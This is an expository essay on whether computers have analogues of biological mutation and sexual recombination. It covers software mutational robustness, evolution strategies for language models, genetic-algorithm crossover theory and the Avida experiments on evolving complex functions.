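In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI theory, and the economist Robin Hanson argued over whether life's history had sped up because evolution itself had changed. This was part of their debate about how quickly an AI might improve itself, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Yudkowsky had proposed that most innovations, such as a better amoeba, leave the process of evolution unchanged, but a few alter it, and then "everything proceeds faster from there". His standard example of such a change is sex, which added recombination to a cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection.

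Hanson treated this as a prediction and tested it in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record: the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, bacteria in filaments at 3.5 billion, single cells with nuclei at 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction in such cells at 1.1 billion, and many-celled animals at 0.6 billion. He thought perhaps two of the five had changed the process of evolution. He granted that the record was poor, but thought it gave Yudkowsky little support. He also argued that the arrival of humans, farming and industry had each raised the rate of growth by a similar factor, though Yudkowsky's view seemed to make the arrival of humans far more important than the other two.

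Yudkowsky replied that population growth is a bad measure of how fast evolution is working. A new kind of wolf that hunts better but needs more food may replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves. Complexity is hard to measure too. A liver fluke passes through a swimming stage, several stages inside a snail and a dormant stage on a blade of grass before a sheep eats it, and the sheep is not obviously more advanced. He preferred to ask how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one.

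He also gave a fuller account, in which the speed of evolution depends on the quality of the possibilities near the current population, on resources such as population size, and on how efficiently the process uses those resources. One innovation can improve the nearby possibilities for the next without changing the process. For example, many-celled bodies allowed cells to specialise, and nerve cells may have made large moving animals possible. Growth can even accelerate exponentially this way, because an organism with more genes has more places where an improvement can occur.

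This version explains why changes to the evolutionary process are rare in the record. A change has to benefit its carriers almost at once, or it dies out. Sex speeds up evolution, but that benefit comes a thousand generations later, too late to help sex spread. Yudkowsky therefore expected most of life's history to consist of ordinary innovations making others possible, some of them with enormous effects.

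Hanson agreed that changes to the process might be bigger than other innovations on average, and that it also matters how many new possibilities an innovation opens. That settled part of the dispute, but by then Yudkowsky's account had become much harder to test. Hanson had already objected that he could not see how anyone could be confident in such abstractions without connecting them to data. This objection is strong because the same account also allows evolution to slow down when the easy improvements run out, and Yudkowsky gave no measurements to show which effect had been larger.

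## Do computers have anything like mutation?

Engineers build ordinary computers to copy data exactly, and a file normally stays unchanged through a thousand copies. Errors do happen, for instance when a particle from space flips a bit in memory, but many machines store extra check bits that let the hardware find and correct a single wrong bit. Cells make occasional copying errors on their own, but to get a steady supply of mutations in a computer, someone has to write a program that makes them.

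Such a program takes its random numbers from a fixed procedure that starts from a number called a seed, so the same seed always produces the same mutations. They are still like biological mutations in the way that matters, because in both cases the chance of a mutation occurring doesn't depend on whether it would be useful. This is what biologists mean when they call a mutation random.

The program mutates candidates differently depending on how it stores them. If they are strings of bits, it flips a bit. Random changes to the letters of a candidate program's source code would mostly produce gibberish, so researchers usually mutate its syntax tree instead, a diagram of the program's structure in which a loop is a branch and the statements inside it are smaller branches. Mutation copies a branch to another place, deletes one, or swaps two. It can do the same to the list of simple instructions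 that the processor runs, where an insertion or deletion shifts everything after it. In a neural network, mutation adds a small random number to each of the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network does.

### How many errors a program can stand

The experimenter also sets the mutation rate, and longer programs tolerate only lower rates. Suppose a program copies itself one instruction at a time and gets each instruction wrong with probability 0.0025. The chance of copying *L* instructions without an error is 0.9975 to the power *L*, which is about 78% for a program of 100 instructions and about 8% for one of 1,000.

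Selection can make up for some of this loss. If the original program leaves *s* copies for every copy a mutant leaves, and a share *Q* of the original's copies are perfect, then it leaves *sQ* perfect copies for every copy a mutant leaves. It persists only if *sQ* is greater than 1. With an error rate *u* per instruction, the program's length *L* must therefore be less than roughly ln *s* / *u*, where ln is the natural logarithm.

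| Copies the original leaves for each copy a mutant leaves | Longest program that selection can maintain at *u* = 0.0025 |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 38 instructions |
| 2 | 276 instructions |
| 10 | 919 instructions |

A program of 1,000 instructions would need to reproduce more than twelve times as fast as its mutants. Above the limit, which biologists call the error threshold, copying errors destroy the best program faster than selection multiplies it. The chemist Manfred Eigen called this loss the error catastrophe. *Constructing universal Phenomenology for biological cellular systems* (2023) derives a similar limit from a model of cells with graded traits. When the mutation rate is too high, the population no longer clusters around a well-adapted type, and gradual evolution stops.

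The calculation assumes that every mutation is harmful and that no mutant mutates back. Neutral mutations, which leave the tested behaviour unchanged, raise the limit because a copy that carries one is as good as a perfect copy. If a third of mutations were neutral, selection could maintain a program 50% longer. But if software is as fragile as many programmers believe, few mutations would be neutral and the limit would hardly rise.

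### Does software break before it bends?

Lanier's complaint that "software breaks before it bends" is the best-known statement of that belief. He asked whether human error makes software unwieldy or whether the difficulty is "intrinsic to the nature of software itself", and he offered only what he called metaphorical support for the second answer. If software is brittle by nature, nearly every random change to a working program should ruin it.

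*Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2012) measured how often programs still work after a mutation. The team used 22 programs with about 159,000 lines of source code in total. Fourteen were in practical use, including the search tool grep and the compression program bzip2. Four came from a collection that software-testing researchers had equipped with thousands of tests, and four were short sorting routines. The team copied, deleted or swapped pieces of each program, both in the syntax tree and in the low-level instructions, and made at least 200 variants with each kind of mutation. A mutation counted as neutral if the variant still compiled and passed every test. The team mutated only code that the tests ran, because a change anywhere else would have passed automatically.

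Overall, 36.8% of the variants passed, and at least 21.2% passed for each program. If copying errors were neutral as often, the length limit for a program with a twofold advantage would rise from 276 instructions to about 438.

A variant can pass because the tests are poor. In one image-handling program, 90% of the low-level mutations passed all ten tests, which probably reflects the tests more than the program. Schulte and colleagues therefore compared groups of programs with tests of different quality. The share of mutations that passed was 26.7% for sorting routines whose tests ran every instruction, 29.8% for the heavily tested collection, and 43.7% for the programs in practical use. The team regards these differences as small. The jump to 43.7% looks large enough to suggest that weak tests inflate the overall figure, but about a quarter of mutations survived even where the tests were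 thorough.

The team also examined 35 neutral variants of one sorting routine by hand, and all still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the blank space they printed, and ten changed internal values without affecting the answer. When variants of this routine only had to compile and run without crashing, 84.8% passed, which shows how much damage a very weak test can miss.

Neutral mutations can also accumulate. Starting from a sorting routine of fewer than 200 instructions, the team applied one mutation after another and discarded any variant that failed. It ended up with a hundred working programs, each 250 mutations away from the original. These programs also tolerated further mutation better, partly because they had accumulated useless instructions. Tolerance still rose slightly when the team stopped the programs from growing.

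So a random change breaks a program more often than not, but far less often than Lanier's phrase implies. Lanier also blamed much of the trouble on "subtle incompatibility" between large chunks of software that people had written for different purposes, which this experiment didn't test. A program that survives the loss of one statement may still fail when someone connects it to another program.

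Neutral variants are useful to evolution because a change that makes no difference now may make one later. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and made 5,000 neutral variants of each program, without using any test that could detect the bugs. In eight of the programs, at least one variant avoided a bug, and in total the variants repaired 12 of the 55 bugs. Most of these repairs changed code some distance from the bug.

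GenProg, a system that Westley Weimer, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues developed from 2009, deliberately searched for repairs. It mutated and recombined copies of a faulty program, favouring those that passed more tests, until one passed them all. A 2012 evaluation cited by Schulte and colleagues reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs, at about $8 each. Miikkulainen and Forrest acknowledge that an evolved repair sometimes passes because of a weakness in the tests, without fixing the underlying fault. GenProg also rearranged statements already in the program, so it could not write new ones. Language models, which can write new code, have since largely taken over this work.

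### Calculating the direction instead of guessing

Developers train most current AI, including language models, by gradient descent, which does not use mutation. They choose a measure of the network's error on a set of examples. A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards through the network's arithmetic to calculate, for every weight at once, how much a slight increase would raise or lower the error. The training program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the whole process many times. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, normally adjusts the weights with gradients too.

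A mutation has no such guidance. About half of all very small random changes to a network improve it, but only slightly. If the network has *d* weights, a random change typically has only about 1/√*d* of its length in the direction of fastest improvement. With a million weights, that is a thousandth, and the rest of the change has little effect on performance.

Gradient descent also alters a single network, without a population of competing copies. A sceptic can therefore fairly argue that training today's most capable systems involves almost no mutation or selection.

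Mutation has one advantage over backpropagation in that it needs only a score, not an unbroken chain of smooth arithmetic from the weights to the error. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trains models to judge their own knowledge, and scores them by comparing a model's answer to a question with its separate answer about whether it knows. The paper argues that standard backpropagation cannot calculate a gradient across the two answers, so it uses random changes to the weights instead.

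### Training networks by random changes

The method it uses, called evolution strategies, descends from Rechenberg's scheme of one parent and one offspring. The modern version makes copies of a parent network, adds different random changes to each, and scores them. It then averages all the random changes instead of keeping only the best copy, giving positive weight to changes whose copies scored above the group's average and negative weight to those whose copies scored below. It adds a small multiple of this average to the parent. The parent therefore moves by (α/*N*) Σ *Z*ᵢεᵢ, where *N* is the number of offspring, εᵢ is the random change to one of them, *Z*ᵢ is its score relative to the group, and α sets the size of the step.

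An example with two weights shows how odd this can be. The parent's weights are 1 and 0, and the best possible weights are 0 and 0. The score is minus the squared distance from the best weights, so the parent scores −1.

| Change to the weights | Offspring's weights | Score | Compared with the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3, 0 | 4, 0 | −16 | −6 |
| −3, 0 | −2, 0 | −4 | +6 |
| 0, +3 | 1, 3 | −10 | 0 |
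| 0, −3 | 1, −3 | −10 | 0 |

Every offspring is worse than the parent because every change is too large. But lowering the first weight still gives better scores than raising it. A smaller decrease, from 1 to 0.5, improves the parent's score from −1 to −0.25.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found the same thing in a language model with seven billion weights. They trained it on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, with 30 offspring in each round. Many offspring beat the parent at first. Partway through training almost none did, yet the parent kept improving. With smaller mutations, more offspring beat the parent, but the parent learned more slowly because chance fluctuations in the scores obscured the differences between good and bad directions of change. Taking a short step in the direction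 of the best mutation alone also worked less well than averaging all 30.

Evolution strategies use mutation without Darwinian selection. The program updates the parent with a weighted average of the offspring's random changes, then discards every offspring. Dailey and colleagues call this a new paradigm, distinct from gradient descent, but their mathematical model makes the two look more closely related. It splits each update into a part along the gradient and a much larger part that is noise. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that, under fairly mild conditions, the expected update approaches the gradient, provided the random changes shrink fast enough as the number of weights grows.

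Until recently, few people expected the method to work on networks with billions of weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), by Xin Qiu and colleagues, applied it to all the weights of existing language models, again with only 30 offspring per round. On Countdown, averaged over the models tested, the method improved on the starting model by 36.4%, compared with 17.9% and about 21% for two standard kinds of reinforcement learning. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), by an overlapping team, describes the method's performance more modestly as competitive with reinforcement learning.

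Those models had already learned language by gradient descent. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch by random changes, with up to 1,048,576 offspring per round. To make this practical, they built each random change to a table of weights from a few rows and columns of random numbers, so a table of a million weights might need only 2,000 random numbers. The model predicted text slightly better than a comparison network they trained by a plain form of gradient descent, with an error of 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58. But the largest run took about 180 times as much processor time. Random changes can evidently train a language model without gradients, but developers have little reason to use them when they take so much more processor time.

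Mutation looks far more powerful when it starts from a large trained model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made 5,000 randomly changed copies of such a model, kept the 50 best and had them vote on each answer. This roughly matched standard training methods, although some of the gain came from better formatting of the answers. Useful variants were rare for small models and more common for larger ones. Most of them did better on one task but worse on others. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on 18 models, with 300 random variants of each, and for 12 of them found variants that did better on a set of school mathematics problems.

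Such gains may not require changing the weights. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced them, then left the weights unchanged and instead added a random bias to the model's output scores. This worked as well or better on most reasoning tasks. They conclude that the improvement can come from producing varied answers, selecting among them and voting, so the gains are weak evidence that a trained network is surrounded by better ones.

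There is also some evidence that evolution strategies do hidden damage. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found that the method came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and reasoning, but that the models lost a good deal of their earlier abilities. By contrast, *Evolution Strategies at Scale* had reported that evolution strategies disturbed the model's behaviour less than reinforcement learning did on a task that rewarded short answers. Abdi and colleagues attribute the loss they found to the size of the changes to the weights. Dailey and colleagues estimate that a model with seven billion weights and 30 offspring moves about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. This hardly lowers its score on the training task, so most of the movement is neutral in the same sense as Schulte's mutations.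 The same objection applies, because the training task doesn't test the model's other abilities.

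## Do computers have anything like sexual recombination?

Each offspring in an evolution strategy has one parent, while Holland's genetic algorithm usually gives each offspring two. One-point crossover cuts both parents' bit strings at the same random place and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. Uniform crossover takes each bit from either parent with equal probability. One-point crossover tends to keep neighbouring bits together, whereas uniform crossover is as likely to separate neighbours as bits at opposite ends of the string.

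Genetic programming, which evolves programs, usually stores them as syntax trees. Its standard crossover picks a random branch in each parent and swaps the two. If every branch returns the same kind of value, the children will always run, but they may not do anything sensible. Suppose two programs compute the average of *x* and *y*, one as (*x* + *y*) / 2 and the other as *x* + (*y* − *x*) / 2. If crossover swaps the branches (*x* + *y*) and (*y* − *x*), the children compute (*y* − *x*) / 2 and *x* + (*x* + *y*) / 2. When *x* is 4 and *y* is 10, both parents give the right answer, 7, while the children give 3 and 11.

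### What Holland proved

In his 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Holland analysed genetic algorithms by following what he called schemas, which are patterns within the strings. A schema fixes the bits at some positions and leaves the others open. Asterisks mark the open positions, so `***1**1*` covers every eight-bit string that has a 1 in the fourth and seventh positions.

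Holland's schema theorem gives a minimum for the number of strings that should carry a schema in the next generation, on average:

expected carriers ≥ *m* × (*f* / *F*) × (1 − *cd* / (*L* − 1)) × (1 − *u*)ᵇ

Here *m* is the current number of carriers, *f* is their average score, and *F* is the average score of the whole population. A pair of parents crosses with probability *c*, the outermost fixed bits are a distance *d* apart, and the string has length *L*. Mutation flips each bit with probability *u*, and the schema has *b* fixed bits.

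Strings A and C both carry the schema `***1**1*`. Their average score is 4.5 and the population's is 3, so selection alone should raise the number of carriers from two to three. Three of the seven possible cuts fall between the schema's two fixed bits, so if 70% of pairs cross, crossover destroys it in at most 30% of cases, leaving at least about 2.1 carriers. The generation worked through earlier had three because A crossed with C, and a cut between the fixed bits doesn't destroy the schema when both parents carry it.

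The theorem is sound, but it covers only one generation. Scores and averages change as the population changes, so a schema that spreads now may decline later. Crossover appears in the formula only as a source of loss, so setting *c* to zero would raise the guaranteed number of carriers. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think crossover helps.

Holland's reason for thinking so was the building-block hypothesis. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest describe it as the claim that a genetic algorithm works well when short schemas with few fixed bits raise the score and crossover can join them into larger schemas that raise it further. Nobody has proved this in general. It may hold for some problems and fail for others, so researchers built a problem for which it ought to hold.

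### The Royal Road

In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) proposed studying artificial problems with the features that seemed most important to a genetic algorithm's success. One of these problems uses strings of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block adds 8 points to the score if all its bits are 1s, and nothing otherwise. A block of 1s is the kind of short, valuable pattern that crossover should be able to collect from different parents. The team expected the genetic algorithm to do well and simple mutation to do badly.

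The most important comparison was with random-mutation hill climbing, a program that has no population. It starts with one random string, flips a random bit, and keeps the change unless the score falls. Mitchell and her co-authors ran both methods 200 times. The genetic algorithm needed 61,334 evaluations on average to find the string of all 1s, and the hill climber needed 6,179, so mutation alone was about ten times as fast.

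Two other hill climbers never found the answer within 256,000 evaluations. They moved only when a flip raised the score, and on this problem most flips leave the score unchanged until the last bit of a block is correct. The successful climber accepted neutral mutations, so it could keep changing bits until it completed a block. For a string of just one eight-bit block, it would need about 301 evaluations. With eight blocks, many flips land on blocks that are already complete, so the last block takes about eight times as long as it would alone. By this reasoning the whole string should take about 6,549 evaluations, which is close to the measured figure.

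The genetic algorithm was slow largely because of an effect called hitchhiking. Suppose one string completes a third block while the others have only two. Its high score gives it many offspring, which inherit whatever 0s it has in the other five blocks. Before long, most of the population has the same 0s in the same places, and crossing two strings cannot replace a 0 that both carry.

The team analysed an idealised algorithm to find out how much crossover could achieve without this problem. At every step, the algorithm makes a completely new random string, and if the string contains a block not seen before, it crosses that block into a stored string. By the team's formula, the algorithm would need about 700 evaluations, roughly a ninth as many as the hill climber. But nobody could use it on a real problem, because it must be told in advance which patterns are valuable.

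The team then tried a 128-bit version with sixteen blocks, which gave small rewards for completing blocks and then for completing progressively larger groups of them. Because the rewards were small, no string could take over the population quickly. The genetic algorithm now completed groups faster than the hill climber and reached the third of four levels about twice as often. Neither method reached the top level within a million evaluations.

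The original result shows that a problem can have obvious building blocks without favouring crossover. If the blocks are independent, mutation can complete them one at a time, and using a population may only hinder the search. The result does not refute the building-block hypothesis, since hitchhiking prevented the algorithm from working as the hypothesis describes.

### Crossing with a random partner

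Crossover brings in material from another successful candidate and also alters a large part of the string in a single step. If a genetic algorithm does well, either effect could be the reason. Terry Jones proposed a way to separate the two effects in *Crossover, Macromutation, and Population-based Search* (1995). The experimenter crosses a member of the population with a newly generated random string instead of another member. The change is still large, but the random string contributes no material from a successful candidate.

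Jones's doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search* (1995), describes the "headless chicken" test, which replaces real crossover partners with random ones. If random partners work as well, crossover is only a large mutation, and a simpler program without a population could do the same job. Jones found cases in which crossover seemed useful but large mutations could match or exceed its gains.

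Crossover did no better on programs stored as trees, where it swaps branches between two parents. *Subtree Crossover* describes two versions of the test that replaced the second parent's material with random material, and both did as well as ordinary branch swapping or better. The paper concludes that branch swapping is better understood as a large mutation that draws its material from the population. *Evolving Computer Programs without Subtree Crossover* reports a system that used six kinds of tree mutation and no crossover. Its results compared well with those of methods that relied on crossover on a set of standard problems, including steering a simulated ant along a trail.

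These were small test problems, and the result of a headless-chicken test applies only to the problem tested. Some researchers drew the opposite conclusion from their own experiments. Funes, in *From Discovery to Abstraction*, found that recombination was fundamental to finding and reusing partial solutions, because crossover copies useful components at random. He still called the result a crude model of evolution. The sceptical experiments show that a program that uses crossover is not necessarily combining useful components from two parents.

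### Jumping across a valley

For decades, researchers believed that crossover was essential for some problems but had only experimental evidence. Jansen and Wegener (1998), in *On the Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms*, proved this for a function called Jump. Jump's score rises with the number of 1s in a string of *n* bits, except for a valley of low scores just before the best string. Crossing the valley requires changing *k* bits at once.

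When *n* = 100 and *k* = 4, the score rises until a string has 96 ones. Strings with 97, 98 or 99 ones score worse than any others, and the string with 100 scores best. A population soon collects at 96 and stays there, because selection removes almost any string with 97 to 99 ones.

To escape, a mutation must flip the four remaining 0s in one step and leave the other 96 bits unchanged. At the usual rate of one flip per hundred bits, the chance is 0.01⁴ × 0.99⁹⁶, or about 4 in a billion.

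Suppose two parents each have four 0s, but in different places. They differ at eight positions, and at each one, one parent has the 1 that the child needs. Uniform crossover picks the right bit at all eight positions with probability 1/2⁸, or 1 in 256. Mutation normally follows and can flip a correct bit, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 650. The chance falls steeply if the parents have 0s in the same places.

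| Positions where both parents have a 0 | Chance that their child is all 1s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 650 |
| 1 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 410,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 260 million |

In the last row the parents are identical, so crossover changes nothing and further progress again requires a fourfold mutation. How much crossover helps therefore depends on how varied the population is. If the 0s were scattered at random, about 85% of pairs would have none in common. But the first string to reach 96 tends to leave many copies with the same 0s, which is another instance of hitchhiking.

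Jansen and Wegener dealt with this by making crossover very rare. In their algorithm it occurs only once in several hundred steps when *n* is 100, so mutation has time to spread the 0s around between crossovers. They proved that under this condition, for any fixed *k*, the number of evaluations the genetic algorithm needs grows no faster than *n*² log *n*. Without crossover, at the standard mutation rate, the number grows at least as fast as *n*ᵏ.

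Few people would use crossover so rarely in practice, and the proofs for realistic rates have been much weaker. Doerr, Echarghaoui and colleagues (2023), in *Lasting Diversity and Superior Runtime Guarantees for the (μ+1) Genetic Algorithm*, showed that a useful amount of variety lasts for a very long time, but could prove only that crossover reduces the runtime by a factor of about *n*. *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (2026) reports no stronger result for the ordinary algorithm. The results are limited because the proofs guarantee only that the parents differ, perhaps in very few positions.

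Opris, Lengler and Sudholt (2024), in *A Tight O(4ᵏ/p_c) Runtime Bound for a (μ+1) GA on Jumpₖ*, proved a much stronger result for a slightly modified algorithm. Each pair of parents produces several children, and only the best of them competes for a place in the population. They proved that, with a large enough population and a moderate rate of crossover, the population approaches the greatest possible variety. A constant fraction of crossovers then takes place between parents that have no 0s in the same positions. They conjecture that the ordinary algorithm behaves the same way, which would fit experiments in which it runs far faster than has been proved.

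*Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* (2025) points out that crossover generally reduces diversity, because a successful child spreads and makes the population more alike. Jump doesn't test the effect of this loss, since the run ends when the first successful crossover reaches the best string. A population that had to cross one valley after another would need to restore its diversity each time. Doerr and colleagues also observe that most evolutionary algorithms in practical use include crossover, although mathematicians have proved an advantage for only a few, mostly artificial, examples.

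### A thousand bits instead of one

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay asked how much recombination could speed up steady improvement, with no valley to cross. In his model, a genome has *G* positions, each with a better and a worse value, and fitness is the number of better values, as it was for the eight-bit strings. In each generation the population doubles by reproducing, and the fitter half survives.

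MacKay found that with mutation alone, a population gains at most about one bit of information per generation. With recombination, it can gain on the order of √*G* bits, where *G* is the number of positions in the genome. For a genome of a million positions, that is about a thousand bits instead of one, give or take a constant factor. This difference helps explain why Yudkowsky counted sex among the rare changes to the evolutionary process itself.

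The square root comes from the spread among siblings. Suppose *G* is 10,000 and two unrelated parents each have the better value at half their positions. They differ at about 5,000 positions, and at each of these a child has an even chance of getting the better value. The children average 5,000 better values, like their parents, with a standard deviation of about 35, which is half the square root of 5,000. In a large family, the better half of the children will average about 5,028. If the genome were four times as long, the spread would double, and so would the gain. When children differ from a single parent by only one or two mutations, there is far less variation for selection to act on.

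The result depends on strong assumptions. Every position contributes to fitness independently, and selection picks out exactly the fitter half. A child also inherits each position independently, whereas real chromosomes pass on long stretches together. A similar argument requires a large supply of beneficial mutations, random mating and perfect selection, according to a summary on the discussion site LessWrong. The gain shrinks as the population becomes more uniform. If the value of one gene depends on which others are present, as it often does, recombination can break up good combinations as well as create them.

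MacKay also counted generations, whereas a computer takes time to score every candidate. A large population may improve quickly per generation but slowly per candidate scored. Crossover does reduce the number of evaluations needed for simple tasks such as maximising the number of 1s, but *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* describes this benefit as smaller than the one on problems where a population gets stuck. MacKay's calculation is therefore good evidence that recombination can be powerful in large populations of organisms, but much weaker evidence of what a programmer gains by adding crossover to a search.

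### Why genes can swap places and code usually can't

In sexual reproduction, before two chromosomes swap segments, the cell lines them up so that each gene lies next to its counterpart. The child therefore gets a version of each gene, whether its mother's or its father's. Exchanging random pieces of DNA instead would be disastrous. *Achieving High-Level Functionality through Complexification* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2003) describes this alignment in *E. coli*, where a protein called RecA pairs a strand of DNA with a matching strand. In test-tube experiments, RecA did not complete the pairing when the fragments did not match.

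Cells sometimes get the alignment wrong. One chromosome can then gain an extra copy of a gene while the other loses one. Misaligned exchanges between the red and green pigment genes are the usual cause of red-green colour blindness in humans.

Branch swapping in programs has no comparable alignment. In the example of the two averages, (*x* + *y*) and (*y* − *x*) both belonged to correct programs, but the first was a total to be halved and the second was a distance to add on. Crossover swaps such branches regardless of what they do, so a child program can receive a part that does the wrong job for its position. Fixed-length strings avoid the worst of this because each position always has the same meaning, but the programmer has to choose those meanings before the run begins.

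Neural networks have a similar difficulty. Reordering a network's internal units usually doesn't change what it does, as long as their connections move with them. Suppose one network has units that do jobs P, Q and R, in that order, and another has them in the order R, Q, P. One-point crossover after the second unit produces P, Q, P and R, Q, R, so each child lacks one of the three units that both parents had.

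Networks that grow during evolution are even harder to align, because the same part may be at different positions in different lineages. In Stanley and Miikkulainen's illustration, an ancestor has genes A, B, C and D. One line of descendants gains E and F, and another gains G, H and I. If crossover matches the genes by position alone, a child can lose D even though both parents had it.

One remedy is a system called NEAT, short for NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies. It gives each new gene the next number in a sequence, and descendants inherit the number along with the gene. Genes A to D might have the numbers 1 to 4, E and F the numbers 5 and 6, and G to I the numbers 7 to 9. When two networks cross, the program lines up genes with the same number and treats the rest as having no counterpart. The child can then keep all nine genes without losing or doubling any. This works because a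 computer can record where each gene came from, whereas living cells have to recognise matching genes by their sequence.

NEAT also uses the numbers to estimate how closely networks are related, and it groups related networks into species. Members of a species share their rewards, so a large species cannot crowd out a small one. A network with a new part therefore gets some time to improve before it has to compete with the whole population. Stanley and Miikkulainen reported that NEAT found solutions five times faster than any earlier method on a task that required balancing two poles at once without full information about their motion. That figure is for the whole system, which also starts with very small networks and adds to them gradually, so it doesn't measure the contribution of crossover alone.

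Common ancestry can also align much larger networks. If developers train several copies of one language model further, each on different material, a given weight in one copy still corresponds to the weight in the same place in the others. Developers can then merge the copies, for example by averaging their weights. In 2024 Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, used an evolutionary algorithm to search for good ways to merge a Japanese language model with models trained for mathematics, all descended from the same original. One version of the algorithm varied how much each parent contributed at different depths of the network, and another varied the route data took through the parents' layers. This resembles sexual recombination more closely than branch swapping does, because matching parts are in matching places. But the researchers chose the parents and the tests,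 as a breeder would.

Another way around the alignment problem is to have a language model read two programs before combining them, which random swapping cannot do. Neither approach has persuaded specialists that computing has an equivalent of biological recombination. Knierim, Versari and colleagues at Google (*BFF*, July 2026) found that well-tuned random mutation produced self-copying programs at least as easily as letting programs run together and overwrite each other. They still believe that recombination is powerful in biology, including horizontal gene transfer, in which an organism acquires genes from another that is not its parent. But they do not regard the interactions between their programs as an effective model of it, and they write that finding good computational versions of crossover and gene transfer "remains an open problem".

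## Can mutation and selection build new functions in programs?

A program that survives a random change, or even loses a bug through one, still does the same job as before. To test whether mutation and selection can give a program a new job, researchers have often used digital organisms, programs that copy themselves with occasional errors inside a simulated computer and compete for memory or running time. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), by Lenski, who also began the *E. coli* experiment, Ofria and colleagues, describes the best-known experiment of this kind.

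The team used Avida, a system that the physicist Christoph Adami began building in the 1990s after discovering Tierra, an earlier world of self-copying programs. In *Digital Evolution* (O'Neill, 2003), Adami says the most important difference between the two is that Avida can reward programs for doing computations.

Each organism in Avida is a loop of instructions that its own simulated processor carries out one after another. The processor has three registers, each holding a string of 32 bits, and two stacks that store more. Only one of the 26 possible instructions, nand, performs a logic operation.

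The team wrote the 50-instruction ancestor by hand. It needed only 15 instructions to copy itself efficiently. The other 35 did nothing, so mutations in them could do little harm. Each population started with 3,600 ancestors on a full grid, and every new program replaced a neighbour or its own parent. Each instruction had a 0.25% chance of being copied wrongly, and each offspring also had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. At these rates, about one in five copies of the ancestor carried a mutation. Each program had a single parent, so there was no crossover.

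A program ran faster if it could perform any of nine logic functions on numbers from its surroundings. Each function was rewarded only once, multiplying the program's speed by 2 for the two easiest functions and by 32 for the hardest, EQU. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and writes a 1 where their bits agree and a 0 where they differ. A program got the reward only if all 32 bits were right.

The only logic operation available was nand, which writes a 0 where both inputs have a 1, and a 1 everywhere else. EQU takes at least five nand operations. The table shows one way to do it, with 1100 and 1010 as the inputs A and B.

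| Step | Operation | Result | Function computed so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A nand B | 0111 | NAND | ×2 |
| 2 | A nand step 1 | 1011 | OR_N | ×4 |
| 3 | B nand step 1 | 1101 | OR_N again | none |
| 4 | Step 2 nand step 3 | 0110 | XOR | ×16 |
| 5 | Step 4 nand step 4 | 1001 | EQU | ×32 |

A real program also has to fetch the inputs and move results between registers. The shortest program the team could write for EQU had 19 instructions, and it couldn't copy itself.

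### Twenty-three populations out of fifty

The team ran 50 populations for about 16,000 generations each, based on the ancestor's rate of reproduction. EQU evolved in 23 of them. It never evolved in another 50 populations where it was the only function rewarded. Those populations tried more variants, about 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million in the first group, because their programs were shorter and reproduced faster. But there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of length 50 alone, so a population without useful intermediate steps had almost nothing to guide its search.

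No particular intermediate step was essential. The team removed the rewards for one or two of the simpler functions at a time, testing all 36 combinations with ten populations each. EQU evolved at least once under every combination and in 124 of the 360 populations (34%), compared with 46% of populations when every function was rewarded. The difference could be due to chance.

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to say they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates, and that EQU never evolved without them. The size of the rewards is harder to defend as realistic. A program with all nine functions runs about 33 million times as fast as one with none, and *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* objects that single gains as large as Avida's are extremely rare in nature. Whether such rewards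 introduce human design is a separate dispute.

### One lineage, step by step

Avida records every program's ancestry, so the team could trace one successful line from the ancestor to the most common program at the end. EQU first appeared at the 111th step, where a step is a generation in which the offspring differed from its parent. Of those 111 steps, 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful.

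Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3% and may have spread only because a beneficial mutation soon followed. But the 110th step destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND, which halved its running speed. Only two programs ever had this genotype, and one of them produced the offspring that could perform EQU. Gaining EQU multiplied the offspring's speed by 32, but the same mutation destroyed its ability to perform AND, which divided its speed by 4. On these rewards alone, it ran four times as fast as the program had before the NAND mutation.

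To check whether the harmful mutation had just happened to come before a very good one, the team reversed it in the first program that performed EQU, and EQU disappeared. So EQU depended on both mutations, although the first had been a serious handicap by itself. In five of the 23 successful populations, the step just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it.

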